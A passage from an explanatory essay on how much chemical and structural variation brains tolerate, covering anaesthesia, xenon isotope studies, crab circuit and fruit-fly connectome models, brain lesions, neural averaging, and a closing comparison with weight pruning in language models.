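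The steepness of the anaesthetic curve partly reflects how similar patients are to one another. Even if each person stopped moving at one exact concentration, slight differences in that concentration between people would produce a smooth curve for the group. The change in a single person is therefore probably even more abrupt than the group's curve.

However, MAC measures movement, which is a poor guide to consciousness. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats and found that their MAC stayed almost the same, so the gas was evidently preventing movement largely through the spinal cord. People stop responding to spoken commands at much lower concentrations. In *Minimum Alveolar Concentration Awake of Xenon*, patients received 0.2 per cent isoflurane as half the dose at which people wake, which puts the full dose at about 0.4 per cent, a third of the MAC.

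The dose alone may not determine whether an animal is awake. In 2010 Eliot Friedman and colleagues reported that mice needed a higher concentration of anaesthetic to lose their responses than to stay unresponsive. Between those two concentrations, a mouse could be in either state, depending on which one it had been in before. Researchers disagree about how strongly this applies to people.

### Unresponsive or unconscious?

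Anaesthetists can test whether a surgical patient paralysed by a muscle relaxant is awake by inflating a cuff around one forearm before giving the relaxant. The cuff keeps the drug out of the hand, so the patient can still squeeze someone's fingers if asked. In a 2017 study by Robert Sanders and colleagues using this isolated-forearm technique, 12 of 260 patients squeezed on request after a breathing tube had gone in. In a 2023 study by Richard Lennertz and colleagues, 37 of 338 adults under 40 responded.

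Only perhaps one or two in a thousand surgical patients remember being awake during the operation, so most patients who squeeze a hand on request under anaesthesia must forget it. This is plausible because anaesthetics disrupt memory at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. Having no memory of an operation is therefore weak evidence that a patient experienced nothing.

A patient who does not squeeze may still be dreaming. Kate Leslie and colleagues interviewed 300 patients as they woke from surgery, and 22 per cent reported a dream. Some of those dreams may have happened while the drugs were wearing off. But in 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues compared three drugs in 18 volunteers, six for each drug. Those who had been unresponsive on ketamine reported long, vivid dreams, while those on propofol or xenon reported no experience. During anaesthesia, the team also stimulated each volunteer's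 cortex with a magnetic pulse, and the electrical response stayed complex under ketamine but became simple under the other two drugs. This agreement between reports and brain activity makes it more likely that propofol and xenon can stop experience, though the volunteers may have had experiences they forgot.

If anaesthetics end experience, they are the strongest counterexample to the claim that minds generally tolerate chemical error. A person can live with four fifths of their serotonin transporters blocked, but an anaesthetic that makes inhibitory currents last a few times longer can end experience within a minute, even though almost every neuron and synapse is still in place. Minds must therefore tolerate only a fairly narrow range of inhibition strength, at least when the change is sudden and affects the whole brain.

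A defender of robustness could answer that brains have a built-in way of switching off, since people fall asleep every night, and that anaesthetics may use some of the same circuits. The brain could be very sensitive to changes in those circuits but tolerate small changes elsewhere, which is a good reason not to generalize from anaesthesia to every other detail of the brain. Still, anyone building a copy would have to get those circuits right, and a map of neurons and connections would not necessarily show how strong the inhibition should be.

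### Do xenon isotopes differ in strength?

Some writers think that much finer details than receptor settings matter. Their main evidence comes from xenon, which has several stable isotopes, forms of the atom with almost identical chemistry but different numbers of neutrons. Only two of these, xenon-129 and xenon-131, have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus act like a tiny magnet.

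In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues compared four xenon isotopes in 80 male mice, 20 per isotope. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so the mice also breathed 0.5 per cent isoflurane. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* explains that Li's team put each mouse on its back and counted it as anaesthetized if it could not turn over within 10 seconds. They then worked out the concentration of xenon at which half the mice would be anaesthetized.

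| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Calculated for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| 134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| 131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| 129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

The mice needed about 45 per cent more xenon if it had nuclear spin, so those isotopes were about 30 per cent less potent. Li and colleagues suggested that xenon with spin might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anaesthetic effect. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose something similar in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*. In their theory, experience arises whenever a quantum superposition (a combination of several possible states) forms, and nuclei with spin could make the brain's superpositions larger.

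The experiment is less conclusive than the last column of the table suggests. The researchers calculated those figures and did not test xenon alone. Suppose they assumed that the effects of the two gases add up. Let $x$ be the xenon a mouse needs with isoflurane, $X$ the xenon it needs alone and $I$ the isoflurane it needs alone. Then

$$\frac{x}{X} + \frac{0.5}{I} = 1.$$

With $x = 15$ and $X = 70$, $I$ is about 0.64 per cent, so isoflurane provided nearly four fifths of the anaesthesia. If one group had accidentally received 0.45 per cent isoflurane instead of 0.5, it would have needed over 20 per cent xenon instead of 15, and that increase is most of the reported difference. There is no sign that this happened, but it shows how exact the gas mixture had to be.

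The uncertainties also look too small. Going from 15 to 70 multiplies the measurement by 4.7, so its uncertainty should grow from 4 to about 19, but the calculated figure still has an uncertainty of 4. If the ± values for the measured doses are standard errors, chance would produce a gap this large between isotopes with and without spin about one time in five. If they describe the spread between individual mice, the evidence is much stronger. Wang and Ozturk think the signal appears robust, but say any interpretation depends on whether other researchers can reproduce it.

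Nobody seems to have published a replication. Neven and colleagues planned to try the isotopes on fruit flies and brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* reported in May 2024 that this work was under way.

Even a successful repeat would not show that consciousness depends on nuclear spin. Turning over is a reflex that the brainstem can control, and rats without a cortex can still do it, so the test does not measure experience directly. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) points out that quantum effects may help birds sense magnetic fields without being what consciousness is made of. A quantum theory of consciousness would also have to explain how the quantum process produces experience and make predictions that ordinary explanations do not.

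Spin could change the strength of an anaesthetic in other ways. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* proposes that spin alters a chemical reaction involving pairs of electrons where xenon binds. Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found such pairs there. They suggest instead that spin affects how easily xenon passes through chiral molecules, which differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Less of the xenon with spin would then reach its target.

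On that account, the isotopes with nuclear spin would be weaker for the same sort of reason propofol was weaker in the mice with an altered receptor, and the mind itself need not be sensitive to spin. Wang and Ozturk propose measuring how well each isotope dissolves in oil and how strongly it blocks NMDA receptors outside an animal. If the isotopes differed in these tests by as much as they did in mice, the way xenon reaches or binds to its targets would explain the result in mice without a quantum theory of consciousness.

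## Crab circuits and fly brain models that vary or omit detail

A drug or an injury changes a human brain in more ways than anyone can measure. The circuit that controls a crab's stomach has only about 30 neurons. Researchers can find the same neurons in every crab, measure their properties and record whether the circuit still works. Computer models allow even more control, because a modeller can give each detail any value or leave it out.

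### The crab's stomach rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* puts the number of neurons at about 26 to 30. The neurons produce a slow rhythm for chewing food inside the stomach and a faster one, the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second. The pyloric rhythm continues even when researchers remove the ganglion and keep it in a dish of salt water.

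Each cycle has three steps:

1. A pacemaker group of three neurons fires a burst of pulses, which inhibits the other neurons.
2. When the burst ends, a neuron called LP recovers from the inhibition and fires its own burst.
3. A group called PY recovers more slowly and fires last. Then the pacemaker fires again.

All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so the rhythm depends on the neurons' tendency to fire when inhibition stops. That tendency comes from the ion channels in their membranes. A channel type's conductance measures how easily ions can cross the membrane through it, and it rises with the number of channels. Researchers also use conductance to measure the strength of a synapse.

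### Twenty million model circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used computer models to find out how exact these settings have to be. They reduced the circuit to three neurons, one for each step, with seven synapses between them. They picked five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons. The chosen neurons had different conductances, but each behaved plausibly for its type.

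Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to strong enough to dictate the receiving neuron's voltage. The three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. Prinz and colleagues simulated every combination:

$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit counted as a match only if each of 15 features of its rhythm was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. For example, a cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order, and 452,516, or 2.2 per cent of the total, matched on all 15 features.

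The matching circuits had very different settings. Each of the 150 combinations of neurons could produce a match with suitable synapses, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak or absent. Prinz and colleagues then looked for circuits within 10 per cent of one chosen circuit on all 15 features, and found that most synapses still covered the full range.

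But about 98 per cent of the combinations failed. A synapse could have almost any strength only if the other settings suited it. Among five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons, one fired in the right order, while the others fell silent in places, burst irregularly or fired in the wrong order. (The 2.2 per cent should not be taken as a general success rate, because it depends on which strengths and neurons the team chose to try.)

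A matching model shows that a combination of settings could work, but it doesn't show that any lobster has it. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether databases of models can reveal how much real circuits vary, and they consider the matter unsettled. A real circuit also has to keep working when its settings are changed by neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons and synapses behave. Prinz and colleagues accept that this requirement might rule out many of their matching models.

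### Variation between real animals

Measurements from real crabs support part of the conclusion. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) report three potassium conductances in the same neuron from 22 crabs. For the three conductances, the highest value was 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9 times the lowest. Some of that spread may be measurement error, and the ranges are much smaller than those of the synapses in the matching models.

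Conductances can also vary together. In 2007 David Schulz and colleagues measured messenger RNA, the template from which cells make proteins, for several channels in identified crab neurons. The amounts differed severalfold between crabs, but they were correlated for some channels, and different types of neuron had different sets of correlations. A neuron with twice the usual amount of one channel might therefore work only because it also has more of another.

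In 2003 Jason MacLean and colleagues showed how this could happen by making lobster neurons produce extra channels for a potassium current that delays firing. The neurons also increased an opposing current, and their firing hardly changed. The opposing current rose even when the extra channels were faulty and could not carry ions, so a change in firing can't have triggered the compensation.

Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, point out that a conductance may vary between animals without compensation simply because it has little effect. To find out whether this or compensation explains the variation, researchers have to change one conductance in one animal and prevent the others from adjusting, which a survey of healthy crabs can't do.

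Boone (2019) argues in *Functional Robustness* that such circuits are cases of multiple realization that philosophers missed because they were comparing humans with octopuses and computers. Like Aizawa and Gillett's example of differences between monkeys, these cases involve only living neurons, so they are not evidence about silicon.

### Why an average can fail

Someone building a brain model might measure each conductance in many animals and use the averages. Golowasch and colleagues tested this approach on model neurons. They gave 2,000 of them random conductances and found 164 that fired bursts with exactly one pulse each. A new neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three pulses per burst.

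To fire a second pulse within a burst, a neuron needs a large sodium conductance to start the pulse and a large potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first one. A neuron with a low value of *either* fires only once. Two of the team's examples, in units of millisiemens per square centimetre, were:

| | Sodium | Potassium | Pulses per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
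| Neuron B | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 225 | 60 | not tested |

Neuron A has too little potassium conductance to fire a second pulse, and neuron B has too little sodium conductance. Their average has a moderate amount of both. Golowasch and colleagues did not test this exact combination, but one of their other neurons had almost the same two values (229 and 60.2) and fired more than once per burst. Its other conductances differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

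Measuring the spread as well as the average did not solve the problem. The team built another 500 model neurons with values within about one standard deviation of the average, taking into account how the conductances varied together. Only 28 per cent fired single-pulse bursts. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several pulses per burst, but a modeller who takes sodium values from one group of animals and potassium values from another can't tell whether it will work.

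### Neurons or synapses?

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tests 100 models of the pyloric circuit, each with different settings. It randomly changes either all 27 conductances of the neurons' own channels or all seven synapses between the neurons, by up to a chosen percentage. In every model, the rhythm fails with smaller percentage changes to the neurons' own conductances than to the synapses.

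Part of the difference could arise because 27 changes are more likely to do harm than seven. But when the researchers changed only two conductances at a time in two of the models, the rhythm usually still tolerated larger changes to the synapses. They caution that a circuit with many excitatory synapses might behave differently.

A connectome, the map of an animal's neurons and their connections, gives a rough idea of how strong each synapse is but does not directly show how many channels of each type a neuron has. For this rhythm at least, channel numbers matter more than synapse strengths, so a copy based on a connectome would lack the more important details.

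### Heating the circuit

Temperature is a harsh test because it changes everything in the circuit at once, by different amounts. Most ion channels open and close two to three times faster for every 10 °C of warming, according to Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range*. Over 16 °C, a process that doubles its speed every 10 °C becomes $2^{1.6} = 3.0$ times as fast, while one that triples becomes $3^{1.6} = 5.8$ times as fast. If the two processes were balanced in a cold crab, this warming could therefore change their relative speed by almost a factor of two.

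The crab's pyloric rhythm keeps its pattern as temperature changes. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) found in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* that the neurons kept their relative timing from 7 to 23 °C even though the rhythm sped up. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) measured an increase from 0.73 to 2.79 cycles a second in crabs that had lived in cold water. To keep its place in the cycle, a neuron that starts firing halfway through would have to shorten its delay from 0.68 to 0.18 seconds. Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) report in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* that the slower chewing rhythm also speeds up and stays coordinated with the pyloric rhythm.

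Above 23 °C the rhythm becomes irregular in many crabs and then stops, at a temperature that differs between animals. Some of the ganglia Tang and Taylor's team tested still had a normal rhythm at 31 °C. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* gives a wider normal range of 7 to 27 °C. The rhythm can return after cooling, but the 2012 study includes only ganglia that recovered at 11 °C, so it does not show how often heat causes permanent damage.

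Heating crab pacemaker neurons reveals differences between animals that do not appear at ordinary temperatures. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated these neurons and heated them. They behaved alike up to 23 °C, but at higher temperatures some sped up, others slowed down and many stopped. One would expect this if the pacemakers had different conductances that produced the same rhythm in normal conditions.

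In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) found that the contributions of different ion currents in model circuits changed as the temperature rose, and that removing the same current could have different effects at different temperatures. An engineer who tested a copied circuit only at 11 °C might therefore leave out a channel that the circuit needs at 20 °C.

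The temperature limit also varies. Marder and colleagues describe crabs caught after the winter of 2011–2012, when the sea was 6 to 8 °C warmer than normal. In four of these crabs, the rhythm did not fail until 36 or 37 °C. Rinberg and colleagues note that this species experiences temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in the wild. It probably evolved its tolerance for temperature changes because crabs without it died, so we shouldn't expect the same tolerance for changes that crabs never encounter.

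The circuit can also recover after losing the neuromodulators it normally receives from neurons elsewhere. Cutting off this supply disrupts the rhythm, but in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, the rhythm returned almost to normal after about 24 hours. Someone who recorded the circuit only on the second day might conclude that it barely needs neuromodulators, although it had failed without them the day before.

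### A fly brain with identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried leaving out nearly everything except the wiring. They started with a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which other researchers had reconstructed from electron microscope images. Their model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. (A fly model from 2019, in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had 20,089 neurons and had to estimate which ones were connected.)

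Every neuron in the 2024 model follows the same two equations:

$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g.$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input it has recently received. The voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a pulse and resets. An excitatory neuron that fires raises the $g$ of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, and an inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a pulse at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

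Shiu and colleagues took every number except the 0.275 from earlier research. They chose 0.275 so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80 per cent of the maximum response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its feeding tube. Software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and that prediction determined whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory in the model.

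The response to sugar depended on the real wiring. Activity in the sugar-sensing neurons reached MN9 in every simulation before the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, but in only 1 of 100 afterwards.

They then tested the model against living flies. In the largest experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the feeding tube moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those did cause movement. Overall, 95 per cent of its predictions were correct. But only 14 of the 106 types caused movement, so guessing "no movement" every time would have been correct for 87 per cent of them.

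Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106 from the light experiment, 84 per cent agreed. The lower figure is more informative because the remaining predictions were less skewed towards one outcome.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had linked one group of taste neurons to attraction to weak salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, the flies extended their feeding tubes less often for weak sugar but still responded to concentrated sugar, as the model predicted. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a neuron involved in grooming and that another would not, although both connect to it directly.

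### How wrong the fly model can be

Shiu and colleagues also changed the model's settings on purpose and counted how many of the 164 predictions were still correct:

| Change to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| All synapses 30% weaker | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 89% |

When the researchers changed the strength of all the synapses, they also adjusted the activity of the sensory neurons to compensate, so the first two changes were milder than they look. Even so, these predictions do not depend on very exact synapse strengths.

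Errors in whether signals excited or inhibited neurons harmed the model's predictions much more than errors in signal strength. About a quarter of the fly's neurons use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons, and the model treats it as always inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. In the light experiment, the share of inactive neuron types wrongly predicted to cause movement rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

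The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between their receptors, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It also leaves out neuromodulators and internal states such as hunger. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, which explains one wrong prediction about a neuron that makes real flies extend their feeding tubes. That neuron is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

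The same simplification would stop a model of the crab's stomach rhythm from working. All the synapses in that circuit are inhibitory, so neurons that are silent at rest and can't rebound from inhibition would never fire. The fly model works with identical neurons because it is mostly tested on whether a signal from one set of neurons reaches another, which depends heavily on the wiring. A rhythm depends much more on how each neuron behaves over time.

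### Newer models, simulated bodies and mouse brains

In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed with artificial networks that the same wiring can produce very different activity, depending on the properties of individual neurons. Even if those properties are unknown, recording a small share of the neurons could be enough to predict the activity of the rest. Someone copying a brain might therefore not have to measure every cell's ion channels, but would need some recordings from the living brain as well as a wiring map.

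In a 2025 preprint, Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the wiring of a fly's nerve cord, which does a similar job to a spinal cord. When they stimulated neurons that trigger walking, the leg motor neurons became rhythmically active, and a core of three neurons was enough to generate the rhythm. So a connectome model can produce a rhythm if its neurons and wiring suit the task.

In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a physical simulation of a fly's body that walks and flies realistically. They trained an artificial neural network to control it by imitating recordings of real flies, and did not copy the network's wiring from a fly's brain. Realistic movement in a simulated fly therefore does not by itself show that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

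In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that Shiu had joined, released a video of a simulated fly that walks, grooms and feeds under the control of a connectome-based brain model. The company called it an embodied whole-brain emulation. Eon says that activity in a few of the brain model's output neurons selects or steers a movement, and separate software works out how to move the legs. The video was a company demonstration, not a peer-reviewed study. The 2024 model's 91 per cent accuracy doesn't apply to the simulated fly, because that figure comes mostly from tests of feeding and doesn't measure how well a whole fly behaves.

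Models of the mouse brain are larger but have less complete wiring. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Later that year, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team estimated the connections from partial data because nobody has mapped all those synapses in a real mouse. The simulation shows that a computer can run a model of this size, but not that the model sees, remembers or decides as a mouse does.

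### Rhythms, reflexes and experience

None of these tests measures phenomenal consciousness. A crab's ganglion keeps its rhythm in a dish, without the crab's brain or body. Few people would take that rhythm alone as a sign of experience, so reproducing it gives no reason to think that a model has any. A fly extending its feeding tube towards sugar is also weak evidence of experience, since people with blindsight can point to a light that they say they don't see.

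The amount of variation a brain can tolerate may also differ between functions. Making inhibition 50 per cent stronger lowered the fly model's accuracy by only two percentage points. In people, anaesthetics that make inhibitory currents last two or three times as long can end experience. The two changes are not equivalent, but if flies have experiences, those experiences could depend on details that the feeding response does not need.

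## Why minds survive some kinds of damage and not others

People can stay conscious after losing half their cortex, but a small lesion in the upper brainstem can leave them in a coma. The table compares the seven human cases. A case has more than one row if similar-looking changes had very different results.

| Case | How much changed | Where and how fast | Age | What survived | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
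| Concussion | Ion balance and energy supply, for days | Widespread, sudden | Any | Usually memories, abilities and character | Some cognitive ability, usually temporarily |
| Deep cooling | Nearly all electrical activity, usually for under an hour | Brain-wide, within about an hour | Mostly adults | Memories and character | Sometimes attention or other abilities |
| Lesion: both inner temporal lobes | About half the hippocampal tissue, plus nearby cortex | Local, sudden | 27 | Consciousness, intelligence, most older memories | New memories of events |
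| Lesion: upper brainstem | As little as a sugar cube | Local, sudden | Mostly adults | Perhaps stored memories | Wakefulness |
| Loss of a hemisphere | About half the cortex | One side, sudden, often after years of disease | Mostly childhood | Consciousness, often language | Sight to one side, strength in one arm and leg |
| Hydrocephalus | The brain's shape; loss of neurons unknown | Widespread, slow | Often from infancy | Sometimes nearly everything | From very little to most abilities |
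| No cerebellum | Perhaps four fifths of all neurons | Local | Before birth | Consciousness, language | Coordination, some cognitive ability |
| Hydranencephaly | Nearly all the cortex | Both hemispheres | Before birth | Wakefulness, responses to people | Language, perhaps experience |
| ALS | Most motor neurons | One type of cell, over years | Adulthood | Often thought and memory | Movement |
| Parkinson's disease | At least 30 per cent of certain dopamine neurons before symptoms | Local at first, over years | Mostly later life | Most abilities at first | Easy movement |
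| Alzheimer's disease | About 60 per cent of neurons in one memory-related layer by very mild dementia | Local, then widespread, over years | Mostly later life | Consciousness, emotion | Memory, later most abilities |
| Antidepressants | About 80 per cent of serotonin transporters | Brain-wide, for months or years | Mostly adults | Nearly everything | Sometimes strength of emotion |
| Anaesthetics | Inhibitory currents two or three times as long | Brain-wide, within a minute | Any | Memories and character | Probably experience, until the drug wears off |

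Brain damage usually does less harm when it happens slowly or early in life, but there are exceptions. Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly but eventually takes most of a person's abilities. Children with hydranencephaly lose their cortex before birth and never learn to speak. The outcome depends more on whether another part of the brain can take over the lost function and has time to do so.

### Spare parts, adjustment and takeover

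Redundancy works immediately. People with one healthy hippocampus rarely become amnesic, and people stay awake when a Wada test switches off one hemisphere. Degeneracy also works immediately if the substitute is already active. For instance, several neurotransmitters help keep people awake, so no single one is necessary.

Even the arousal system has some redundancy between left and right. According to *Coma and cerebral imaging*, a brainstem lesion that does not reach the midline usually does not cause coma. But the two sides of the brainstem are so close together that one blocked artery can destroy both. A structure may therefore seem to have no substitute because the same injury usually destroys its substitute too. The hemispheres are much larger and have separate arteries, so one injury is less likely to disable both, but *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* lists extensive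 damage to both hemispheres as another cause of coma.

Homeostatic adjustment, which brings a quantity back towards its usual level, takes longer. Surviving dopamine neurons make more dopamine, and lobster neurons with extra channels for one current increase an opposing one. Boone argues that this kind of feedback is often what makes a system robust, and that it also hides causes from researchers. In a house with a good thermostat, for example, the indoor temperature hardly changes with the weather, so someone who compared only records of the two might conclude that cold air has no effect on houses. Similarly, the number of ion channels in a neuron could strongly affect its firing yet show no correlation with it across healthy animals. The thermostat's protection also ends abruptly once the heater is at full power.

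Takeover by other tissue is slower still, and tumours show that the speed of damage matters. *Neuroplasticity* reports that people with slow-growing gliomas (tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells) tend to have fewer deficits than people who have had a stroke. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* describes a slow-growing glioma in the motor cortex, after which the area that controlled movement shifted backwards across one of the cortex's main folds. Part of the advantage may not come from takeover, because a slow tumour can spread between neurons that still work, whereas a stroke kills them. Factors other than speed also matter. *The Effect of Right Temporal Lobe Gliomas on Left and Right Hemisphere* found shared changes in brain activity in three patients, although some had slow-growing tumours and others had aggressive ones.

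### Why averaging protects against scattered loss

Suppose that 10,000 neurons all signal the brightness of a light, and that the correct signal for this light is 20 pulses. Each neuron is typically wrong by $\sigma = 5$ pulses. If the errors are independent, some neurons fire too often and others too rarely, and most of the error cancels out. The typical error in the average of $M$ neurons is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}},$$

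which is $5/100 = 0.05$ pulses for 10,000 neurons. If half of them die at random, the error rises only to 0.07. If 99 per cent die, it is still only 0.5.

Now suppose that every neuron survives, but a drug makes each one fire half as often. The average falls to 10 pulses, and it would still be 10 with a million neurons, because averaging can't reduce an error that all the neurons share.

Real neurons share some of their errors even without a drug, partly because they receive some of the same input. If $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two neurons, the typical error in the average becomes

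$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}},$$

which follows from a formula in *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*. As $M$ grows, this approaches $\sigma\sqrt{r}$ instead of zero. Farbodkia, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *How noise correlations impact the amount of information in superior colliculus*, measured an average correlation of 0.14 between neurons in monkeys that respond to the same part of the visual field. With that value, the example gives:

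| | Neurons left | Average signal | Error if independent | Error if $r = 0.14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.87 |
| Half die at random | 5,000 | 20 | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| 99 per cent die at random | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| Drug halves all firing | 10,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 10 |

Correlated errors make a healthy group of neurons much less accurate, but they also make losing neurons matter less. In this case, losing 99 per cent of the neurons increases the error by only 3 per cent, because the lost neurons mostly had the same errors as the ones that remain.

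This may help explain why animals seem to have far more neurons than some tasks need. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* estimates that about 75 reliable neurons would be enough to tell the angles of lines apart as well as an animal can. A mouse has about a million neurons in the primary visual cortex of each hemisphere. However, the estimate ignores correlations between neurons, and the other neurons have other functions, such as covering the rest of the visual field. Real neurons also differ in what they respond to. Theoretical work that Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding* suggests that this diversity can overcome the limit set by correlated errors. If so, each neuron adds more information, and losing many would do more harm than the table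 suggests.

The example also assumes that the next neuron responds to the average. If it responds to the total, killing half the neurons has the same effect as using the drug to halve every neuron's firing, since both reduce the total from 200,000 pulses to 100,000. The brain would then need a homeostatic adjustment to compensate, such as doubling the strength of the remaining synapses. That adjustment would correct the effect of the drug too, because the error is the same in every neuron. A shared error can therefore be harmless if the brain has time to adjust. It has weeks to adjust to an antidepressant, but an anaesthetic can end experience within a minute.

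Many injuries and diseases do not kill neurons at random. A stroke kills neighbouring neurons, which often carry the same signal. ALS attacks motor neurons in particular, so a muscle can end up with no working neurons whose signals can be averaged.

### Random loss and targeted loss

Averaging works among neurons that do the same job. To study how losses affect areas with different jobs, researchers delete parts of a map of the brain's connections and watch what happens to the rest.

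In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) used scans of five men to map the connections between 998 areas of the cortex. When they deleted areas at random, the remaining network stayed connected until almost all the areas were gone. When they deleted the areas with the most connections first, it broke apart after about three quarters were gone. But when they started with the areas that lay on the most shortest routes between other areas, it broke apart after only 164 deletions, or 16 per cent. Networks rewired at random, with each area keeping the same number of connections, stayed connected through more than 700 deletions made in this way. The weakness therefore comes from how the cortex's connections are arranged, probably because a few areas link its clusters.

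Alstott and colleagues also simulated activity in the network after lesions that each removed 50 neighbouring areas, about 5 per cent of the cortex. A lesion centred on the right anterior cingulate significantly changed 26,384 of the correlations between the surviving areas, while one of the same size in the right parietal lobe changed only 830. Yet patient R, who lost almost all of his anterior cingulate on both sides, was still self-aware about three decades later. The simulation covers only the immediate change in activity, not recovery or what a person could do.

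Deep structures matter too. In *The hubs of the human connectome are generally implicated in the anatomy*, Crossley, Mechelli and colleagues (2014) mapped 401 regions in 56 healthy people and found that the most connected, called hubs, included parts of the thalamus and hippocampus. Global efficiency, which is high when signals can travel between regions by short routes, fell much faster when they deleted hubs first than when they deleted regions at random. *Connectomic Insights into Topologically Centralized Network Edges and Relevant Motifs* reports a similar result for connections. Removing the most central 20 per cent reduced efficiency by over 40 per cent, while random removal reduced it slowly.

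Random removal can also make a brain look more robust than it is. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* describes a group of 50 neurons in which only one carries any information. If researchers remove 10 at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of removing that one. Over many attempts, average performance falls gradually as they remove more neurons, as if every neuron contributed a little. But in each attempt, the group keeps either all of its information or none. A gradual decline across many patients or animals, like the one Lashley saw in his rats, could hide a part that each individual needs.

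### A comparison with artificial networks

Large language models are artificial neural networks that generate text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers can remove, or prune, weights by setting them to zero. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) cite research in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* in which trained networks tolerated the removal of 30 to 50 per cent of their weights without retraining. But Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text.

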